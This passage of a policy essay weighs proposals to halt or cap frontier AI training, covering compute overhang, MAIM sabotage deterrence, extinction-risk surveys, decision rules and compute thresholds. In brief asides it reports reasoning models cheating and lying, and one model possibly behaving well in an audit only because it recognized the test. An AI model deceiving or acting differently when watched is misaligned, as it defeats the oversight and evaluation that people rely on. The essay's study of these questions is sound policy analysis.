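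If they are right, there is little reason to limit training, even briefly. They are more open to short delays before release. They rank voluntary tests of new models among the milder government measures, and think such tests, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

### Safety research needs new models

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make AI less safe. Belrose agrees with Yudkowsky that engineers normally make technology safe by trial and error, but expects this to work for AI too if progress is gradual. A pause in 2023 would have limited alignment researchers to studying GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align quite well.

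Belrose compared this to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, and Belrose thought they achieved very little. MIRI, then the leader in this kind of work, later said its efforts had failed. Belrose also doubted that anyone could hold back capabilities while alignment advanced, because many techniques improve both. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it better behaved and more useful.

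Events since then have supported only part of this argument. Belrose thought it would be almost impossible for a model to trick the training process, because the training software can adjust every weight, and that training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to harm people. Yet the cheating and lying that MIRI points to are especially common in the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This weakens Belrose's case for optimism, but it is also good evidence that researchers learn from new models, because they could hardly have studied this behavior in GPT-4. Amodei, who now wants to slow down, agrees that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

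A halt today would leave researchers with much better models to study. The MIRI draft would allow them to keep running existing models, but not to retrain them extensively. Scher and colleagues add that new models would let researchers experiment on systems closer to an AI that could take over, but even after the best experiments, the first attempt to align such an AI would have to work.

Some opponents of a long halt would instead use AI labor to do the safety research that a halt would allow time for. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded, had this goal. The researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris describe a version in which developers would get perhaps ten years' worth of human work from possibly misaligned AIs in one year. Scher and colleagues think this might succeed if the developer were cautious enough, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

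The harm a halt would do to safety research depends on how long it lasts. A wait of a few months between models hardly sets researchers back, since they have barely begun to understand the models they have. After 20 years, they might have learned most of what they could from studying the old models. Plan A largely avoids this problem.

### What piles up during a halt

Gradual progress lets people find and fix problems while AI is still fairly simple. The Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* describes the worry that a pause would replace gradual progress with a sudden jump, because companies would resume with better chips and methods than they had when they stopped. This is the overhang that Carlsmith mentions.

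Suppose governments forbid new frontier models for five years, but scientists keep improving chips and training methods through small experiments. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Five years at that rate gives a factor of 4. Better methods, at the threefold yearly gain that MIRI assumes, add a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Then:

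4 × 243 = 972

A company with the same budget as before could train a model as good as one that would have needed 972 times as much compute when the halt began. Without a halt, the same improvement would have arrived at a rate of about four times a year, with new models along the way to learn from. The size of the jump depends on what the rules cover:

| Rule during the five years | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Jump when the rule ends |
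|---|---|---|---|
| No new frontier models | 4× | 243× | 972× |
| Compute capped at the size of today's largest runs | 4× | 243×, used as researchers find it | 4× |
| No new frontier models and no research into better methods | 4× | none | 4× |
| The same, with no improvement in chips | none | none | none |

In the second row, companies keep building better models under the cap, so there is little pent-up progress to release when it ends. The cap also slows AI much less. The other rows assume perfect enforcement. They also assume that a company can use all its new advantages at once, but it would probably need time to get much larger training runs working.

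Methods matter far more than chips in this example, and they may be improving faster than the example assumes. MIRI published an analysis in December 2025 suggesting that the compute needed to match an existing model might fall by a factor of 60 in a year. At that rate, one year of research would add more to the overhang than ten years of better chips, which give a factor of 16. This supports the unpopular restrictions on research in MIRI's draft. Belrose was criticizing pauses that did not restrict chip development, whereas the MIRI draft would restrict chip design and let its council limit chip production.

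Supporters could also lift a halt in steps, but Belrose expects politics to disrupt any careful schedule, with countries arguing over when to resume and companies pressing to start. Even lifting the halt slowly would let the available hardware grow faster than it would have without a pause.

There is little historical evidence that technologies jump ahead after a pause. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for pauses that had an outside cause and were followed by rapid growth, and found one partial case. The land speed record hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, first because of the Second World War and then because private buyers could not easily get jet engines. Drivers with jet-powered cars then broke the record repeatedly for two years, but it never quite returned to its old trend.

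AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and students move to other fields, and manufacturers have less reason to improve a component when its main customers cannot use it. But few of the technologies in the survey had been banned and then fully released, so the survey is weak evidence of what would happen if one were. Better AI software can also spread much faster than a new kind of engine. If bans do tend to become permanent, the danger of a jump is smaller, but that is a problem for people who want only a temporary halt.

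*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes between an overhang that makes a halt harmful and one that only makes it less useful. Suppose companies would otherwise build a dangerous model in two years. A five-year halt would delay it by at least three years, even if they caught up very quickly afterward. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safety researchers could do in those extra years, compared with what they would have learned from the models the halt prevented.

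The problem is small for short delays. At the example's rate of about fourfold growth a year, a 60-day delay would build up a gain of only about 25%.

### Protecting the leaders

Limits on AI can also protect the companies that already lead. A large company can afford licenses and audits more easily than a new one. The proposed 15% cap on capabilities work would let a company with ten times as many chips as a rival use ten times as much compute for that work. Even the MIRI draft would protect leading companies, because they could keep selling their existing models while nobody else would be allowed to do a new training run of the same size.

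Karpf's suspicion of Anthropic's call to slow down is an example of this worry. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the leading companies' support for a slowdown as a rare moment of agreement. A distrustful reader could take that for an agreement not to compete.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. If a few companies supply the models behind most products, one flaw can make all those products vulnerable, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at those companies would have full access to the best models, so outsiders could do less to check the models' safety.

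Supporters of limits can answer that these effects depend on how governments write the rules. Under a fixed ceiling, the richest company can use no more compute per training run than its smallest rival. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would leave most small developers alone, and Plan A would make companies publish their research, which would eliminate the advantage the leaders get from keeping it secret. If a halt protected the leaders best, they would presumably ask for one, but Amodei opposes it.

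The charge is partly valid against every kind of limit, and strongest against licenses and agreements that the industry designs for itself. Giving outside researchers access to the best models would address part of it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain AI development without first negotiating a limit. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to start such a project.

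The strategy is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a government threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help.

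Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that large AI projects are easy targets for sabotage because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too big and hot to hide underground, and because most AI companies have poor security. Barnett and Scher mention two precedents, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

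MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) agrees that governments will act, but doubts that sabotage would stop a determined rival. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed them down. A government that expected to gain world dominance might accept such delays, so its rival would have to threaten something much worse, which would raise the risk of war.

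Another weakness is that the trigger, an intelligence recursion, would come very late, perhaps too late to respond. Companies could also approach it so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack. AI's share of the research at leading companies is already growing in this gradual way.

Governments would also have to know what their rivals were doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, describes two possible mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm, much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised many people in January 2025. Each side would know the other might panic, so both would have a reason to strike first.

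Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM. They want governments to agree on inspections, explain in advance how they would respond, and avoid fortifying their data centers. They think a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also don't think a trigger has to be exact. The United States has never said precisely how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down its power grid.

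That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country that loses its power grid knows at once that something has happened, whereas a secret research project may show no outward sign. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence because it would slow both sides, but warns that if projects became resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only option left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

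MIRI would keep the threat but move the trigger much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or the data centers where chips are concentrated, which are easier to watch and disrupt than a research program. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could eventually support earlier triggers, and see deterrence as a path to agreements that governments can enforce. If the trigger were the concentration of chips, MAIM would become a way to enforce a compute cap.

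## Does an uncertain chance of extinction justify a fixed limit?

Supporters of a halt cannot show that superintelligence would kill everyone, and opponents cannot show that it would not. Much of the dispute is therefore about how governments should act when they do not know the odds. Scher and colleagues make the fullest case for acting early. Their reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction differ widely, but many are around 10% or higher.
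2. Even a 10% chance is intolerable.
3. Extinction is irreversible, so nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.
4. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model.
5. Governments should therefore set the limit low and bring it into force early.

Scher and colleagues support the second step by comparing AI with other technologies. Governments impose strict rules on nuclear power, for example, to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But a regulator who refuses to license a reactor can be fairly sure that nobody will run it, whereas a treaty on AI might fail. The conclusion therefore also depends on the limit removing enough of the risk to outweigh its drawbacks.

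### Where the 10% comes from

Scher and colleagues cite two individual estimates. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Neither figure is strictly an estimate of extinction. They also cite a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

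The survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is the largest of its kind. In the fall of 2023, the researchers questioned 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences during the previous year. They gave random groups of respondents different versions of many questions to see how much the wording mattered. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. MIRI's 38% is at the bottom of that range.

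Many researchers put the risk at 10% or more, but the typical answer was lower. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one version of the question, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was higher because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

The answers also changed a lot with the wording. As a group, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047 and be able to take over every *occupation* by 2116, though the two questions are nearly the same. If wording can move a forecast by 69 years, the respondents' figures for extinction are probably not very firm either. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*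 suggests that the survey may also have been biased toward alarm.

Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many skilled AI researchers know little about the core ideas of AI safety. Some of them may underestimate the risk because they have not studied it, but the people who study it may also be mostly those who were already worried.

Individual researchers' estimates of AI risk became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn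 companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10% and called this "ridiculously high". Paul Christiano, a longtime safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

The table lists some of these figures alongside the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament and an estimate for Yudkowsky that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collected.

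| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled general forecasters, 2022 tournament | median 0.38% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | median 3% | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment |
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
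| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | Extinction from AI |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | more than 95% | "Doom", with no agreed definition or date |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that such estimates are hard to compare because people define "doom" differently and often give no time frame. People also make different assumptions about how governments and companies will respond. Someone may give a low figure because they expect governments to halt dangerous projects in time, and it would be a mistake to use that figure as an argument against a halt.

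Researchers seem to want slower progress now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey is evidence of what researchers want governments to do, but it does not make any estimate of the chance of extinction more accurate.

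### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a normal technology, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no good way to justify such estimates to a skeptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Astronomers have never seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate the risk because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI might escape human control.

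That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. The 2022 tournament brought AI experts and skilled general forecasters together for months and paid them to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while three-quarters of the general forecasters put it at 1% or less.

A good record on other questions does not show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1% and so would badly exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk. Detecting the difference would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

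They suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some safety circles a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also objects that a figure like Hubinger's 10% makes a claim with no data behind it seem scientific.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They would therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. They think governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

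In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends the use of probabilities. Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, points out that a word like "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Analysts have little history to draw on when estimating the risk of nuclear war, but governments still have to plan for it. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Foreign Policy judged an attack unlikely and Al Jazeera published an article ruling one out. The average forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, about two weeks before the invasion.

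The Ukraine example shows that forecasters can do well on an unusual event when evidence keeps arriving. We can infer less from it about extinction from AI, on which forecasters have had much less evidence. Hickman's stronger point is that Narayanan and Kapoor cannot avoid forecasting either. They think restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they do not explain how anyone could know this if the risk is unknowable. One reader of their essay added that a policy that helps when the risk is negligible should also help when the risk is high.

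Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify putting the chance of extinction at 10% rather than 1% or 30%. This weakens any argument that depends on the exact figure, but it does not show that the risk is small, and putting the burden of proof on one side does not reduce it. It also makes some alternatives to a fixed limit hard to apply. A regulator could hardly enforce the maximum of 1% existential risk per month that Lifland and colleagues suggest if nobody can estimate these probabilities.

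### Four rules for choosing

Decision theorists have several rules for cases like this, and they do not all require probabilities:

- *Expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.
- *Maximin*: choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without using probabilities.
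- *Minimax regret*: for each possible state of the world, work out how much worse an option would do than the best option in that state. This difference is the regret. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.
- *Robust choice*: choose an option that does acceptably well across all the plausible assumptions, even if it is not the best under any of them.

The table below shows how they differ, using invented scores in which 100 stands for a safe superintelligence that arrives soon and 0 stands for extinction. A halt scores 95 if alignment is easy, because people have waited for benefits they could have had earlier. It scores 80 if alignment is hard, because the wait is longer. It scores 0 if a covert project builds a misaligned superintelligence during the halt, because everyone dies.

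| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard and the treaty holds | Alignment is hard and a covert project defeats the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt | 95 | 80 | 0 |

If a covert project is impossible, the worst result of racing is 0 and the worst result of halting is 80, so maximin favors the halt, however small the chance that alignment is hard. Many informal arguments for a halt resemble this one. But if a covert project is possible, both options have a worst result of 0, and maximin favors neither. Comparing the second-worst results would break the tie in favor of the halt, but that goes beyond maximin.

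Maximin therefore favors a halt only if the halt's own worst case is better than extinction. That worst case could be tyranny, even without misaligned AI. A covert project might build a superintelligence that obeys its owner, who could then rule the world permanently. Officials might also use the treaty's surveillance powers to keep themselves in office. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would have to give such outcomes a score below 0, and maximin might then favor racing.

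Racing could also end in tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that the monitoring they propose could help an authoritarian government, but they think the present course is more dangerous because perhaps one to ten people would control the first aligned superintelligence. If both options could lead to permanent tyranny, their worst cases are equal again. Maximin compares only the worst cases and ignores how likely each option is to lead to them, which is what the two sides disagree about.

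Minimax regret gives a clearer answer. If alignment is easy, halting scores 5 points less than racing. If alignment is hard and the treaty holds, racing scores 80 points less than halting. If a covert project wins, both options score 0, so the regret is 0 for each. The largest regret is 5 for halting and 80 for racing, so the rule favors halting, and the possibility of a covert project makes no difference. The rule would favor racing if halting scored more than 80 points less than racing when alignment is easy. A permanent halt, for example, might score only 15 in that case, for a regret of 85.

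Expected value requires probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that alignment is hard, and *c* the chance that a covert project defeats the treaty if it is. Then:

race = 100 × (1 − *p*)

halt = 95 × (1 − *p*) + 80 × *p* × (1 − *c*)

If the treaty is certain to hold, halting is better whenever *p* is above about 6%. That threshold rises to 11% if a covert project has a 50% chance of defeating the treaty, and to 38% if it has a 90% chance. The decision can therefore depend as much on the quality of the inspections as on the risk from AI. For example, a government that put *p* at 10% should halt if it trusted the treaty completely, but race if it thought the treaty as likely to fail as to hold.

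In this table, the halt is also the robust choice, because it does almost as well as racing when alignment is easy, much better when alignment is hard and the treaty holds, and no worse otherwise. But governments could also prepare the means to stop, as Carlsmith recommends, and decide later whether to use them. That would give up much less than a halt if the risk turned out to be small. If the risk turned out to be large, preparing would help only if governments recognized the danger in time, which anyone who accepts the fourth step of the MIRI argument will doubt.

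Irreversibility also favors acting early, because governments can lift a halt but cannot reverse extinction. Scher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the length of a halt, proposing an agreement that would permit a long one even if leaders later decided that a short one was enough. But if a halt delays cures, its effects are irreversible for the people who die waiting, even though humanity as a whole can resume development.

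### How much risk a halt would have to remove

The 5-point cost in the table was arbitrary, but lives can be counted. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that safe, advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a halt delays it by ten years. The halt then costs 60 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the halt breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

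60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on how much good the AI would do and how long the halt lasts. The next table gives the required reduction under other assumptions, with the population and number of deaths held constant.

| Share of all deaths that AI would prevent | Ten-year halt | Thirty-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.75 points | 2.25 points |
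| Half | 3.75 points | 11.25 points |
| All | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |

A halt would remove only part of the extinction risk. Suppose the risk without a halt is 10%, the treaty has a 50% chance of holding, and research during a successful halt would eliminate half the risk. The halt would then lower the risk by 10% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. That reduction would justify a ten-year halt if AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, but not if it would prevent half.

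On the same assumptions, the 3% estimate from the tournament's AI experts gives a reduction of 0.75 percentage points, exactly the break-even figure. At the general forecasters' median estimate of 0.38%, even a perfect halt would not be worth 60 million lives. The choice of estimate therefore matters a great deal to anyone who counts only people alive today, which is a problem for both sides because nobody knows which estimate is right.

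The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that for these people the benefits could justify very large risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which the players could simply decline to play. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured aging. Launching it at once, rather than never, would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below

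1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a permanent ban and cares only about people alive today. But MIRI wants to build superintelligence eventually, so the relevant choice is between launching now and launching later. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting for safety research, the best delay is usually between zero and several years. It is longest when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly. There is little need for a long wait if safety improves very quickly, and waiting usually achieves little if safety barely improves.

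Including future generations changes the calculation considerably. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* describes an earlier essay in which Bostrom estimated that humanity could spread into space and eventually support more than 10²³ lives. With that many lives at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by less than one in a quadrillion would be enough to justify a halt that led to 60 million deaths. Such reasoning would justify nearly any sacrifice for nearly any reduction in risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

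Carlsmith gives future people a lot of weight but doesn't reach this conclusion, because waiting is also dangerous. Humanity might destroy itself with nuclear weapons or an engineered disease before it builds a superintelligence that could prevent this. If the chance is about 0.1% a year, as Carlsmith assumes, a ten-year halt has to lower the risk from AI by at least 1 percentage point to offset it. This is close to the 0.75 points in the simplest calculation above.

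Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a well-run pause would easily meet this standard, since researchers would make the easiest safety improvements first, but later years might not. He therefore criticizes supporters of a halt who would keep it in place until someone has something like a proof of safety, and those who think a risk of 1% or less justifies a halt without asking how fast the risk is falling. His argument is a stronger objection to the length of MIRI's proposed halt than to starting one.

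### Which rule the proposals follow

None of the main proposals relies purely on maximin. Yudkowsky's 2023 plan comes closest in tone, since he would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent superintelligence. But he thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. At an estimated probability above 95%, expected value leads to the same conclusion, so he doesn't need a special rule for worst cases.

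Scher and colleagues also rely mostly on expected value, using a lower estimate of the probability of extinction and a very large loss. They advise leaders to weigh the likelihood and consequences of the risks and benefits of halts of different lengths, which a follower of maximin would have no reason to do. They even accept some danger so that people can keep benefiting from existing AI. Their draft leaves AI chips in use, although destroying all of them and the factories that make them might force a country that broke the agreement to spend a decade or more rebuilding.

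They come closer to worst-case reasoning when they choose the thresholds. They set these low because a limit that is too high could lead to extinction, whereas one that is too low would only deprive people of some useful AI. This resembles minimax regret. It is reasonable as long as people lose little from a low limit, but it gives no way to tell when the limit is low enough, since a lower one would always be a little safer.

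Aguirre comes nearest to maximin in *Keep the Future Human*, when he asks for something like a mathematical proof of safety before anyone raises the cap. So does Häggström, who compares the situation to driving in fog and thinks the only safe thing to do is stop the car. Neither considers what happens while everyone waits, and stopping is safe only if no other danger arrives in the meantime.

Nuclear regulators set a maximum level of risk and forbid anything above it, whatever the benefits. MIRI borrows this approach when it calls a 10% risk unacceptable. The limit is on probability rather than compute. It makes sense for a reactor because engineers can calculate the risk, and a country that rejects the reactor can get its electricity from another source. Nobody can calculate the risk from superintelligence, and there may be no other way to get some of its benefits.

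### The separate case for a fixed line

A government that considers the risk of extinction serious might still have regulators judge each training run separately, approving small steps and refusing large ones. The case for a fixed limit depends less on the size of the risk than on how people behave once there is a rule.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay (Aguirre, 2025), distinguishes between AI that governments should manage and AI that they should prohibit. Governments have to manage the powerful general models that already exist, and doing so involves many gray areas and requires strong institutions. A prohibition should be defined as clearly as possible, and governments should have practical ways to verify and enforce it. Compute suits a prohibition because officials can count and audit it with little ambiguity, whereas inspectors from rival countries might never agree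 on whether a training run was reasonably safe.

A limit with no exceptions is also harder to bargain away. Suppose a regulator can approve exceptions, and a company asks to exceed the limit by 10%. The extra risk is tiny, the company has already paid for the chips, and a refusal would delay a popular product. The next company asks for 10% more than the first got, and points out that nothing bad happened. After 25 such approvals, the largest permitted run is more than ten times the original limit, although no single decision seemed reckless. If the rule allows no exceptions, the regulator doesn't have to win this argument every time.

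The economist Thomas Schelling explained why some limits hold better than others. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Each person could guess that the other would think of it, even though nothing else made it a better place to meet. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, and he thought limits in war worked the same way. Enemies in the Second World War could keep to a rule of "no gas" without negotiating, while "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

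A focal point would help an AI treaty because each government has to predict what the others will tolerate. If everyone knows that a training run above the limit will bring a response, governments are less likely to provoke each other by accident. Carlsmith argues that the United States and China may both prefer to go slowly if each expects the other to, and a clear rule makes that expectation easier to form. If runs were approved case by case, each country would have to wonder whether the other's latest approval was an honest decision or the start of a race.

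These advantages are weaker if the line can move, as both MIRI's draft and Aguirre's plan allow, because every change is an opportunity to bargain. MIRI's exceptions for uses such as medical technology also bring back some of the discretion that a fixed line is supposed to remove. But if the line never moves, better algorithms may soon let developers build the models it was meant to prevent.

### Does the argument favor a particular number?

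The case for a fixed limit is no stronger for 10²⁴ FLOP than for 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, because inspectors can measure training runs against any of them. Larger runs are easier to detect because they need more chips or more time. This is a slight reason to set the limit high, but uncertainty about where the danger begins is a reason to set it low.

Schelling's argument does not settle the matter either. Negotiators would more readily agree on 10²⁴ than on 3.7 × 10²⁴ because powers of ten are natural stopping places, but 10²³ and 10²⁶ are equally round. One advantage of 10²⁵ is that companies and lawyers already use it because of the European Union's AI Act, although there it triggers duties and does not forbid anything.

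The most natural focal point may be the size of the largest training run so far, rather than a round number. A ban on anything larger is easy to understand and would not make any existing model illegal to reproduce. Aguirre's ceiling was close to this when he proposed it. The rule would be useless if the largest models were already dangerous, or if developers could make them dangerous with better methods and the same compute. MIRI's limit, which dozens of existing models exceed, has no such focal point and would need a stronger agreement to support it.

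A number can become a focal point after governments agree on it. The figure of 150 kilotons had no special significance before the United States and the Soviet Union wrote it into a treaty on nuclear tests. Negotiators therefore don't have to choose a compute limit that already stands out, but they need evidence about what developers can build with 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP and how quickly that is changing.

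## Does training compute measure what is dangerous?

Every compute cap assumes that a model trained with more computation is more dangerous. This assumption holds fairly well for models of the same kind built at about the same time. Developers can use scaling laws to estimate, before a training run, how much better a model will predict text if it is trained with more compute, and models that predict text better are usually better at other tasks too. The companies with the most chips have also tended to build the most capable models. Nobody has trained a general model near the frontier from scratch with 10²² FLOP, the amount the MIRI draft would leave unsupervised.

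The assumption is much less reliable for comparing different kinds of models. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than every chatbot, but was trained with a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute. The American executive order of 2023 partly accounted for this by requiring reports on general models above 10²⁶ operations but setting the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

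Danger also depends on what a model tends to do with its abilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that Anthropic released in December, reports that the company ran the same automated audit on four models that had gone through post-training together. The larger models seemed to behave better, with the score for misaligned behavior falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Anthropic calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests and may have behaved well for that reason.

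*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding what a developer has to do. A fixed ceiling relies more heavily on compute, because it forbids every run above the limit without a closer look.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing models from different years that perform equally well and calculating how much less compute the later ones needed.

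MIRI's threefold yearly figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. They then fitted equations that predict a model's loss from its size, its training data and its year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A halving time of *h* months means that efficiency improves each year by a factor of

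2^(12 ÷ *h*)

This gives 2.8 for eight months, 5.3 for five months and 1.8 for fourteen months. "Threefold" is therefore the middle of a wide range, and the data end before the first reasoning models were released.

Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used test scores instead of loss. Most tests are informative for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. The researchers therefore estimated each test's difficulty and each model's capability on a single scale, so they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They compared the compute used by equally capable models and found that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. This figure may be higher partly because test scores reflect post-training as well as pre-training.

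The factor of 60 in MIRI's December 2025 analysis is much less certain. Newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training, which does improve them. But their developers are also more likely to have tuned them for the tests, and their training data is more likely to contain the questions. A small new model can therefore match an older one's test scores without being as useful.

### What a 10²⁴ cap permits after five years

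Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers go on improving their methods. After some years, a run at the limit produces a model that would have needed more compute when the treaty began:

equivalent compute = cap × (yearly gain)^years

After five years, this gives

10²⁴ × 3⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at threefold progress

10²⁴ × 6⁵ ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at sixfold progress

| Years after the cap begins | Equivalent at threefold progress | Equivalent at sixfold progress |
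|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

If progress is threefold a year, the strictest cap in the debate would permit the equivalent of a 10²⁶ run after a little over four years. At sixfold a year, it would do so after about two and a half years, and by the fifth year a legal model would match one trained with almost eight times the compute allowed by the 10²⁷ ceilings. The two estimates differ by a factor of 32 after five years, so drafters cannot confidently choose a cap meant to last that long.

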